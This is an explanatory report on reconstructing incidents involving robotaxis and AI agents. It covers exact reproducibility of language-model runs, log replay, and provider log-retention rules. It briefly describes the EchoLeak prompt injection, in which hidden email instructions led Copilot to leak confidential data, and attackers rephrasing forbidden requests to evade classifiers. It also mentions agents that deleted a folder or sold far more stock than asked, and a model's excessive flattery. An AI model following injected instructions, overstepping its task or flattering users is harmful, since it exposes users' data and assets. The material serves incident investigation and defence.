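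They could still explain in detail why the car dragged the woman. Just before impact, the lidar sensors no longer detected most of her body, only a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact instead of a frontal one. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject the spot and keep moving.

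Exponent called the car's misclassification of the collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But by Exponent's own account, a correct map would apparently also have kept the car still, because the car had already reached an acceptable stopping place. Rerunning the incident with a corrected map could test this.

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023 and said that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". *Automated Driving System* (2025), the closing summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes this statement but describes no test that supports it. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had shut down.

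### Who held the Cruise data?

Cruise controlled the evidence from the first night. According to Cruise, police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video. That video ended before the dragging. The car's full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, became available at 2:14 a.m., and staff were notified at 6:28 a.m.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day. In those briefings, Cruise relied on the full video to show the dragging and did not mention it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and NHTSA was still asking for data on November 27, in its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023).

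Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation also did not establish exactly what the company's remote assistance team saw that evening. One remote operator had told a Cruise interviewer that they saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV", and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, and interviewed neither because one declined and the other never replied.

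Exponent's independence is also open to question. Stanford CIS (2024) described it as a firm known for working with defendants and noted that the published analysis was heavily redacted. Exponent acknowledged that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

### One log, two verdicts

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, roughly when she landed in its lane. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

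Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drew a harsher conclusion from the same material. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines in the two commissioned reports, both of which had excluded safety engineering from their scope. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. It sped up by about 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for the possibility that they might collide. After the Nissan struck her a few feet away, the robotaxi lost track of her.

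Koopman's argument is stronger. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, more than two seconds before the last moment for braking, and Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with that gap. Redactions hide much of Exponent's working, so there may be an explanation that readers can't see. But the two also disagree partly because Exponent compared the car with a reasonable human driver, while Koopman compared it with what its sensors and computer made possible. Rerunning the software can't settle which standard is right, because it only shows what the car would do.

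The same issue arose in January 2026, when Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that one of its cars had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The report led NHTSA to open an investigation, recorded in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A log can show the car's speed and when it braked, but investigators have to judge whether that was cautious enough.

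### A wrong answer from Michigan

Outsiders brought Waymo's trouble with school buses to light. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency opened its inquiry in October 2025 after a media report about a car in Atlanta. There had been no crash for Waymo to report. Texas officials then found that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update.

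On January 12, 2026, a self-driving car again passed a stopped school bus in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

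The bus carried cameras that could film the car stopping and moving off, but the question and answer exchanged between the car and a person presumably came from Waymo's records. Without those records, the case would look like another failure to recognise a school bus. The log led investigators to shift their attention from the software to the exchange.

A rerun of the driving software would add little. The software would probably drive on again if it received the same "No", and would presumably wait if it received a "Yes". Neither result would explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer about a bus with flashing lights. To explain that, investigators need to know what was on the assistant's screen, how much time the assistant had, and what training Waymo had given. They could also ask why Waymo's design let one mistaken reply send the car past a bus whose stop arms were still out.

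The board had not determined a cause when it published these facts in March 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on March 25 and that the board added the case to its investigation. Koopman judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem.

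## Can a logged run be reproduced exactly?

A language model's run can be reproduced exactly, but usually only on a server that engineers have set up for it. The model's input is text, which investigators can restore perfectly. This should make an exact rerun much easier than resimulating a self-driving car, which requires generating new camera images as soon as the simulated car leaves the recorded path.

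### Seeds and temperature

The random draw behind each token is the easiest part to reproduce. Software makes these draws with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain how most modern serving software uses them. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

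chosen token = the *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

An investigator who has the seed can regenerate every random number gᵢ. At temperature zero, the token depends only on the scores. In either case, identical scores must lead to the same token.

The model's scores for possible next tokens vary slightly from run to run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates randomness in sampling, which a seed fixes, from numerical differences, which engineers can remove only by changing the serving software. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording the seed but cautions that it doesn't guarantee an exact repeat, even on a local machine.

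### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so most additions involve some rounding. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 0.1. In the first line, the computer has to store 100,000,000,000,000,000,000.1, which has 22 digits. The usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

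Language models commonly run in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. BF16 can store 1 and roughly 1.0078, but nothing in between. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 is slightly nearer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the total rounds up. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1. In FP32, a format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same result.

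### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got exactly the same numbers each time. It showed that differences between runs of a language model mostly don't come from the chip's parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers used to blame.

The order of addition changes mainly with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, divide their work differently for different batch sizes. With many requests, a kernel can give each processor core a whole sum, but with only a few, it may split one sum among several cores to keep them busy and then combine the partial totals. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

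To repeat a run exactly on such a server, an investigator would therefore also have to recreate the traffic, which an incident log is very unlikely to record.

A server has **batch invariance** if a request gives the same numerical result regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. Engineers can achieve this by making every kernel add up a request's numbers in a fixed order, though this slows the server.

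Without batch invariance, setting the temperature to zero is not enough to reproduce a run exactly. Rounding differences rarely matter when one token is much likelier than the rest, but they can decide a near tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software correctly picked the likelier token both times, so the answers split at that word, and the model generated every later token from a different preceding text.

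### A thousand questions about Feynman

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

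Deterministic generation was slower in a test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of hardware as well as batch size. They ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes.

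The differences were large enough to change test results. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, was run in BF16 on 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On a second set of 500 problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

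Models that don't reason at length varied much less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation on the competition problems was 1.71 points. Reasoning models write far more text, and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. This is a problem for investigators trying to replay an agent's run, because agents also tend to write long chains of thought.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

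None of these remedies works retroactively. If a failure happened in BF16 on a busy server, rerunning it in FP32 or with batch-invariant kernels will give the same answer every time, but that answer may not match the logged one. In the Feynman experiment, a single repeatable answer could have matched at most 78 of the original 1,000 answers. A reliable exact rerun is possible only if the provider was already using deterministic software when the incident happened.

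### Is deterministic serving practical?

In early 2026, providers still had a good reason to refuse to offer deterministic inference, because it slowed their servers. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, had both added deterministic modes based on the Thinking Machines approach. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. In tests for *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant kernels cut output by up to 74%.

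By November the slowdown from making runs reproducible had shrunk sharply. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own, but results still vary because the software switches between kernels, or between settings of the same kernel, as the batch changes. Detent fixes those choices in advance. On models with 30 billion and 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. Runs with a recorded seed repeated bit for bit, even in different batches.

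Xin and colleagues also tested a standard SGLang server without such protection. When they changed only the server's load, the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. A provider can hardly dismiss differences this frequent as too rare to matter in an investigation.

Detent's guarantee applies to one deployment with one set of fixed choices. A provider that retunes the software for new traffic would have to keep the old settings and the old model version to rerun earlier incidents.

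A deterministic mode may also not be fully deterministic. Under the strict definition that Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose in *Vosti*, two requests with the same model, configuration, prompt and starting state of the random generator must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position both reach. The researchers tested vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed at least some tests of every kind.

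Vosti, their own serving program, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also proved mathematically that its design meets the definition under stated assumptions. Vosti was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

Hardware also limits exact reproduction. *EigenAI* (2026) tested 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs and identical software, and every run matched. Between an H100 and the older A100, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. A difference that small could still change the outcome when two scores are nearly tied.

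A run may not reproduce exactly even when the model and input are fixed. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 such repeated runs matched token for token. The paper attributes the other four to the order of floating-point operations but does not identify the kernel responsible. Investigators should therefore repeat a known run several times on their own equipment before drawing conclusions from a mismatch with the log.

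### How small risks add up

Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently in a rerun. The chance that all *n* tokens match is 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 90% for a 1,000-token answer, 37% for 10,000 tokens, and 1 in 22,000 for a 100,000-token agent run. For the 100,000-token run to match nine times out of ten, engineers would have to reduce the chance of a mismatch to about one in a million per token.

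The figure of 1 in 10,000 is too low for an ordinary server. In the Feynman experiment, the most common answer made up only 7.8% of answers, so two picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. A constant risk per token would have to be at least 1 in 400 to produce so few matches.

The risk is actually concentrated at near ties, which is why all 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. A long answer with no near ties could match every time, but an agent that writes 100,000 tokens will almost certainly encounter some. A rerun that diverges can still be useful as another sample of the agent's behavior, but investigators can't treat it as the original event.

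### Feeding the log back in

Investigators can stop errors from compounding by giving the model the whole log as input, including the text it wrote during the incident, instead of letting it choose tokens. The model then calculates the probability of every possible next token at each position. If rounding changes the most likely token at position 500, position 501 still follows the logged token, so the replay doesn't diverge from the log. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this is often three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the GPU can process many positions at once.

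In the invented case of the agent that deleted the Old folder, an investigator could multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the delete command to get the probability of that exact command. If the result is high, deletion was likely once the agent had written its reasoning. If it is low, deletion may still have been likely, because the agent could have deleted the folder with many slightly different commands.

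The same calculation closely approximates the model's internal states at every position, so specialists can look for the concepts that were active just before the deletion without reproducing the run exactly.

The recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals because servers process a long input differently from text they are generating. When Qin and colleagues fed generated text back into SGLang in one of its deterministic modes, only 3 of 384 sets of scores were identical to the originals. On standard software, Xin and colleagues matched between 1.0% and 47.7% of token probabilities exactly. Both tests count a difference in the last digit as a mismatch, and most investigations can tolerate differences that small. But an investigator shouldn't rely on one token having been slightly more likely than another.

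A mixture-of-experts model can be harder to replay exactly because it sends each token through only a few of its parts, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on other requests in the batch. *AgentReplay* (2026), a system for comparing the speed of serving software, can record which experts handled each token and use the same ones in the replay. A similar record would help an investigator recompute the model's internal states more faithfully.

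Feeding the log back can also show whether the text came from the model the provider names. Karvonen and colleagues generated text in various set-ups, fed it to a reference copy of the model, and checked how often the copy would have picked the same token with the expected seed.

| How the text was generated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as the reference copy | 99% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
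| Different type of GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Different serving software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The right model can reach a match rate of 85% even with the wrong seed, because most tokens are easy to predict. Investigators therefore have to compare a match rate with the rates for known set-ups. With matching hardware and software, the method could distinguish a compressed model from the original almost without error after about 300 tokens. The comparison is harder when the provider uses different software. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a legitimate change of software lowered the match rate almost as much as compression did.

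*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a related approach in which the provider commits cryptographically to a particular model and later proves that a run stayed within an agreed numerical distance from it. The paper justifies this tolerance by calling exact reproduction infeasible. Detent and Vosti have since shown that this is too pessimistic, but a tolerance is still useful for providers with several types of hardware.

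Investigators need the weights and the complete text, including any hidden reasoning, to feed a log back through the model. They also need the seed for the token check, except at temperature zero. Internal states alone are weaker evidence of where a text came from, because a model produces them for any text, including text a person wrote. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could invent an answer, run it through the right model and obtain a perfect match.

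Feeding the log back to the model also can't show what the agent would have done after a different choice. Testing that requires the model to generate new text, and the agent will then need access to its tools.

### Returning recorded results

Calling the tools again can give different results or repeat the harm. Software developers had a similar problem long before AI agents. A record-and-replay debugger saves what a program receives from outside, such as the time, a file's contents or a reply from a website. When the developer reruns the program, the debugger supplies the saved values at the same points, so the program repeats its original run. *Good to Go* (2026) names the debugger rr and tools that replay saved web responses as forerunners of replay for agents.

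In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record the result whenever an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. In a full replay, their software returns these recorded results and never runs the model. They replayed their six test incidents 20 times and found no differences, though this was partly guaranteed because they used simulated models with fixed outputs. Recording adds little time, about 23 millionths of a second per step.

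A full replay can show how the scaffold handled the model's output, but not why the model produced it. It also can't test a repaired tool. In one of the incidents, an agent that was asked to trade about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A replay that returns the recorded sale never runs the trading tool, so it would show the same sale even if the developers had since added a limit to the tool.

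Chawla and Koul therefore let developers choose which steps to run live. They replayed the model's recorded sell order but ran the trading tool live with a new limit, which blocked the sale. This shows that the limit would have stopped that order, but not what the agent would have tried next, because the model wasn't run live.

The recording has to cover everything that can vary between runs. If developers forget to mark a call for recording, it runs live during the replay and may return a different result. If a live step can delete files, developers need to run it on a disposable copy of the system.

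Investigators can also replay the recorded steps up to the moment of failure and then let the real model continue. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tried this on 536 failed runs by teams of agents, all at temperature zero. When they restarted a task from the beginning, the same failure occurred 68% of the time, and in all three attempts for 41% of cases. Replaying the recorded steps first raised these figures to 81% and 52%.

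The recorded steps matched every time, so the remaining differences came from what happened afterwards or from mistakes by the AI judges that compared the failures. In one case, the agents called Wikipedia successfully in the original run, but in the replay Wikipedia rejected the request because it had received too many. In another, three replays with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers, with no tool calls between the history and the answer.

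Most of these replays reused only two or three recorded steps. When they reused nine or more, the advantage over a full restart grew to about 26 percentage points. Recording therefore seems most useful for long runs, which are also the hardest to reproduce from the start.

### Several agents at once

When agents work together, a replay can produce a different result even if every model call is deterministic. Suppose one agent lists a folder while another renames the files in it. If the listing finishes before the renaming starts, the first agent sees the old names, and otherwise it sees some new ones. The order can depend on how busy the model's server was. Even if each agent's log is complete, investigators need a shared record of timing to tell why the agents received the inputs they did.

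Luan and colleagues record both which events depended on which and the order in which they happened, because the dependencies alone often allow several orders. During a replay, their software compares each request with the next one on record and stops at the first mismatch. It can detect that the agents have acted in a different order, but it doesn't force them into the original one. Chronicle does not capture parallel tool calls, and it can miss a change of order if each type of call still occurs the same number of times.

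The risk of divergence also grows with the number of agents. Ten agents that each write 100,000 tokens produce a million in total. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of differing in the replay, the chance of an exact match is effectively zero. One changed word in a message can then alter the input of every agent that reads it.

Feeding back the logs still works because investigators can do it one agent at a time, calculating how likely each agent was to write what it did, given the messages it had received. But they have to run the agents together again to find out whether the group would have failed if one message had arrived a second later.

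## What do the logs keep, for how long, and what do they leave out?

Investigators can rerun an incident only if someone kept the log. AI companies delete most of their copies within about a month, and a surviving log may still omit whatever made the agent act as it did.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information that can help explain an agent's failure, in three groups.

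| Group | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts; user prompts; outside information such as web pages; logs from the parts of the scaffold; reasoning; responses and actions; metadata such as timestamps |
| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs; artifacts such as scaffold code; settings such as seeds, version and temperature; access to the model and system |
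| Tool information | Identity and version; available actions; usage guides; access requirements; stored data about the user; state; errors and limitations |

They mark two of these, the settings and the access to the model and system, as mainly useful for reconstructing an incident. The activity logs matter just as much for a rerun, because they hold the complete input. The tool information helps investigators rebuild the environment if the rerun departs from the log.

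Thirteen of the 18 items can each reveal only one kind of cause. For example, a system prompt can reveal a system factor, and the contents of a shopping cart can reveal a contextual one. Investigators looking for cognitive errors have to rely on the other five items: the reasoning, the responses and actions, the metadata, the settings, and access to the model.

Ezell and colleagues want published incident reports to give the exact model and system version, the settings that aren't sensitive, and redacted logs. Developers would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. Users have some of the information, such as the permissions they gave the agent and the software libraries on their computers.

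### What outsiders could learn about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal confidential data. The user didn't have to click on anything. Researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a demonstrated flaw and not as actual harm, because nobody documented a customer who had lost data.

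Public advisories describe the attack but not why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized the difference and followed the commands anyway. In the first case, Microsoft could mark untrusted text more clearly. In the second, clearer marking would probably do little, and Microsoft would have to change the model's training or block the action.

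Outsiders also can't fully assess the scaffold's filters, because Microsoft hasn't published their design. To settle the matter, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning, and the change logs for its defences. Investigators with those records and the old version could also test whether Microsoft's patch removed the weakness or only stopped emails like this one.

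The public record of EchoLeak is typical for agent failures. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of agent incidents and demonstrated flaws from 2022 to 2026. They had to enter the agent's tool access as "unknown" in all of them, and in 390 the sources didn't mention how the safeguards had performed. Nobody could rerun an incident from a catalogue like this, although it can help developers decide what to test.

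### Thirty days

In late 2026, the usual storage period for business customers was 30 days. The periods below come from the companies' own policies. OpenAI has separate policies for its API, through which other companies' software calls a model, and for its chatbot (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*). Anthropic has separate policies for businesses (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*), for consumers (*How long do you store my data?*) and for its strongest models (*Covered Models*). Google sets the rules for models on its cloud service.

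| Service | Standard period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it; nothing under a zero-retention contract |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years; nothing under most zero-retention contracts |
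| Claude Fable and Mythos, from version 5 | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Longer during a safety investigation; temporary zero retention for some customers |
| Claude consumer apps | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years; de-identified copies up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | No routine abuse log | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days |
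| Strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | No log for projects with approved zero retention |

The longer retention periods mostly apply to content that looks like misuse, and accidents usually don't look like it. When the design firm's employee typed "tidy up the Projects folder", a safety classifier would not have flagged the request or the deletion, so the provider would delete the log on the normal schedule. On Google Cloud, there might be no log at all, because Google stores prompts to most of its own models only after a classifier has flagged them. By default, it doesn't store even flagged prompts from customers with a negotiated master agreement.

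Users can sometimes preserve evidence, perhaps without realising it, by giving feedback: Anthropic keeps the data connected with a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI users can also help its staff find the right logs by attaching a conversation ID to a complaint.

Thirty days of log retention is far longer than the two hours of audio on an older cockpit voice recorder, but an AI incident can take much longer to notice than an air crash. An agent might delete a file in March that the firm doesn't look for until June. Investigators can also request data late. US regulators were still requesting it from Cruise eight weeks after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted the log by then.

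Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay but often misses the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were failures of the services themselves, and a deletion that follows a valid command is probably even harder for software to recognise as a failure.

Customers can keep their own logs for as long as they like, subject to privacy law, and these are often the best evidence. OpenAI's compliance service for large customers holds data for only 30 days, so OpenAI advises customers who want to keep it longer to download the logs continuously. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the Gemini API keeps a log for the developer by default for some calls, and for a wider range of calls in projects created since October 26, 2026. As a result, a small firm that never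 changes its settings will now often have a log it would have lacked before.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider stores no prompts or responses after processing a request, with narrow exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Investigators can use these results to confirm that a request looked harmless, but not to rerun anything.

Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases. They suggest that strict eligibility rules for zero retention could at least reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Vetting could plausibly reduce misuse, but it would not stop a hospital's or bank's agent from misreading a folder. The organisations with the best reasons for zero retention are often those where an agent's mistake would do the most damage.

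### Six months, from December 2027

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, have a similar duty to keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the required period as at least six months. Under the full wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and other laws, especially those on personal data, can override the six-month minimum.

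None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few days earlier. The National Law Review reports that the duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

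A lawful log may still lack the detail needed for a rerun. Article 12 spells out minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the Act requires logging of "events relevant for" its purposes. A company could probably comply by logging timestamps, decisions and error messages, without keeping the complete prompts needed to rerun a language model.

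The duty to keep logs may also apply to a company that doesn't run the model. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with software that a small firm built on a hosted model. The employer and the small firm have to keep the logs they control for six months, but the model's provider may delete its copy after 30 days. If the small firm logged only each applicant's score, nobody will have the prompt once the provider deletes its copy. The rules probably wouldn't cover the design firm's tidying agent, because cleaning up folders is not a high-risk use.

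### Who benefits from deletion?

Prompts contain medical questions, legal problems, unpublished accounts and other people's secrets. Once a log is deleted, nobody can steal, leak or misuse it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that compulsory storage conflicts with many organisations' security duties and with their promises to the people they serve.

Anthropic heard similar objections from the more than 100 customers it consulted for *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. They also have to notify their own customers and update contracts whenever an additional company stores their data.

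Removing names from the logs only partly protects privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Redaction also complicates replay because it changes the model's input. If an investigator replaces a customer's name with "[NAME]" and the agent no longer deletes the folder, the redaction may have changed the agent's behaviour.

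Providers keep logs to detect attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A classifier that checks each request separately can miss the pattern. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of storage for its strongest models, including for business customers who previously had zero retention.

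Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data-logging requirement would be unpopular. Anthropic also worried about losing business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps control of the data. In September Anthropic announced a similar system and offered eligible customers zero retention on its strongest public models until that system was ready. Anthropic attributed the change to the needs of regulated industries, but OpenAI's offer probably made those needs harder to refuse.

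Under both systems, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account. When OpenAI's software detects a problem, OpenAI learns only the problem's category and severity, and the customer decides whether to share more. This protects privacy and keeps evidence that zero retention would have destroyed. But a rerun needs both the provider's model weights and the customer's input. After an accident, each company may suspect that the other was at fault, and either could prevent a rerun by refusing to cooperate.

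Nobody knows in advance which requests will end in an accident, so investigators need logs of all of them to be kept for a while, though not necessarily for years. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. They would also allow longer storage where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions.

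### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would normally have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted evidence of what its models had written for users. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered most versions of ChatGPT and the API, including chats that users had deleted. The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as customers with zero retention, whose data OpenAI had never stored.

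Users were angry to learn that "deleted" chats still existed. VentureBeat quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, who thought paying customers might well move to companies that could still follow their own retention policies because they weren't under a court order. OpenAI appealed, calling the demand overbroad.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. The company kept a limited set of chats dated April to September, excluding those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These chats probably include some from late April in which GPT-4o was excessively flattering. But only a small legal and security team can access them, and OpenAI can use them only to meet legal obligations, so researchers can't use them to study the flattery.

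The order was a poor model for incident investigation because it covered millions of people whose chats had nothing to do with any failure. A request to preserve one customer's logs from one afternoon would raise far fewer objections, but it has to reach the company before the logs expire. Providers could help by letting customers preserve a log with one click as soon as they suspect an accident, without having to prove that one occurred.

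### What else shaped the run

A record of everything the model read and wrote would settle many questions about context. Investigators often start with less, such as a user's saved chat or a customer's error log. Records can also be unreliable. The transcripts of the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had gaps and altered entries.

A saved chat usually omits the system prompt, which developers often revise. In September 2024, for example, Anthropic changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt to instruct the model not to call news from after its training "unverified or rumors". Ezell and colleagues could quote that change because Anthropic had published it, but many companies that build products on someone else's model keep their system prompts secret. An investigator who pastes a saved chat into the API without the original system prompt is doing a changed rerun, perhaps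 without realising it.

Chatbots may also add notes from the user's earlier conversations to the model's input. According to OpenAI, even a temporary chat in ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, custom instructions and plugins if the user leaves personalisation on. The visible messages may not show which memories the model received. Memories also change, so a user who repeats a question a month later could unknowingly give the model a different input.

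Web pages are easier to preserve, as long as the log contains the text the agent read. The address alone isn't enough, because the owner may have since updated the page, or an attacker who planted instructions there may have removed them. Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to archived versions of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. But a public archive may have saved the page on a different day, or never saved it, so agents should store their own copy.

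Tools are harder to log because much of their state never appears in the conversation. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record that state before, during and after the agent's use, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart. Current services make this difficult. When OpenAI runs an agent's commands in a hosted container, a temporary computer environment, it deletes the files when the container expires, though it may keep the prompts and responses for weeks afterwards. If the agent uses another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies, so an investigator could have a different deadline for getting each tool's records.

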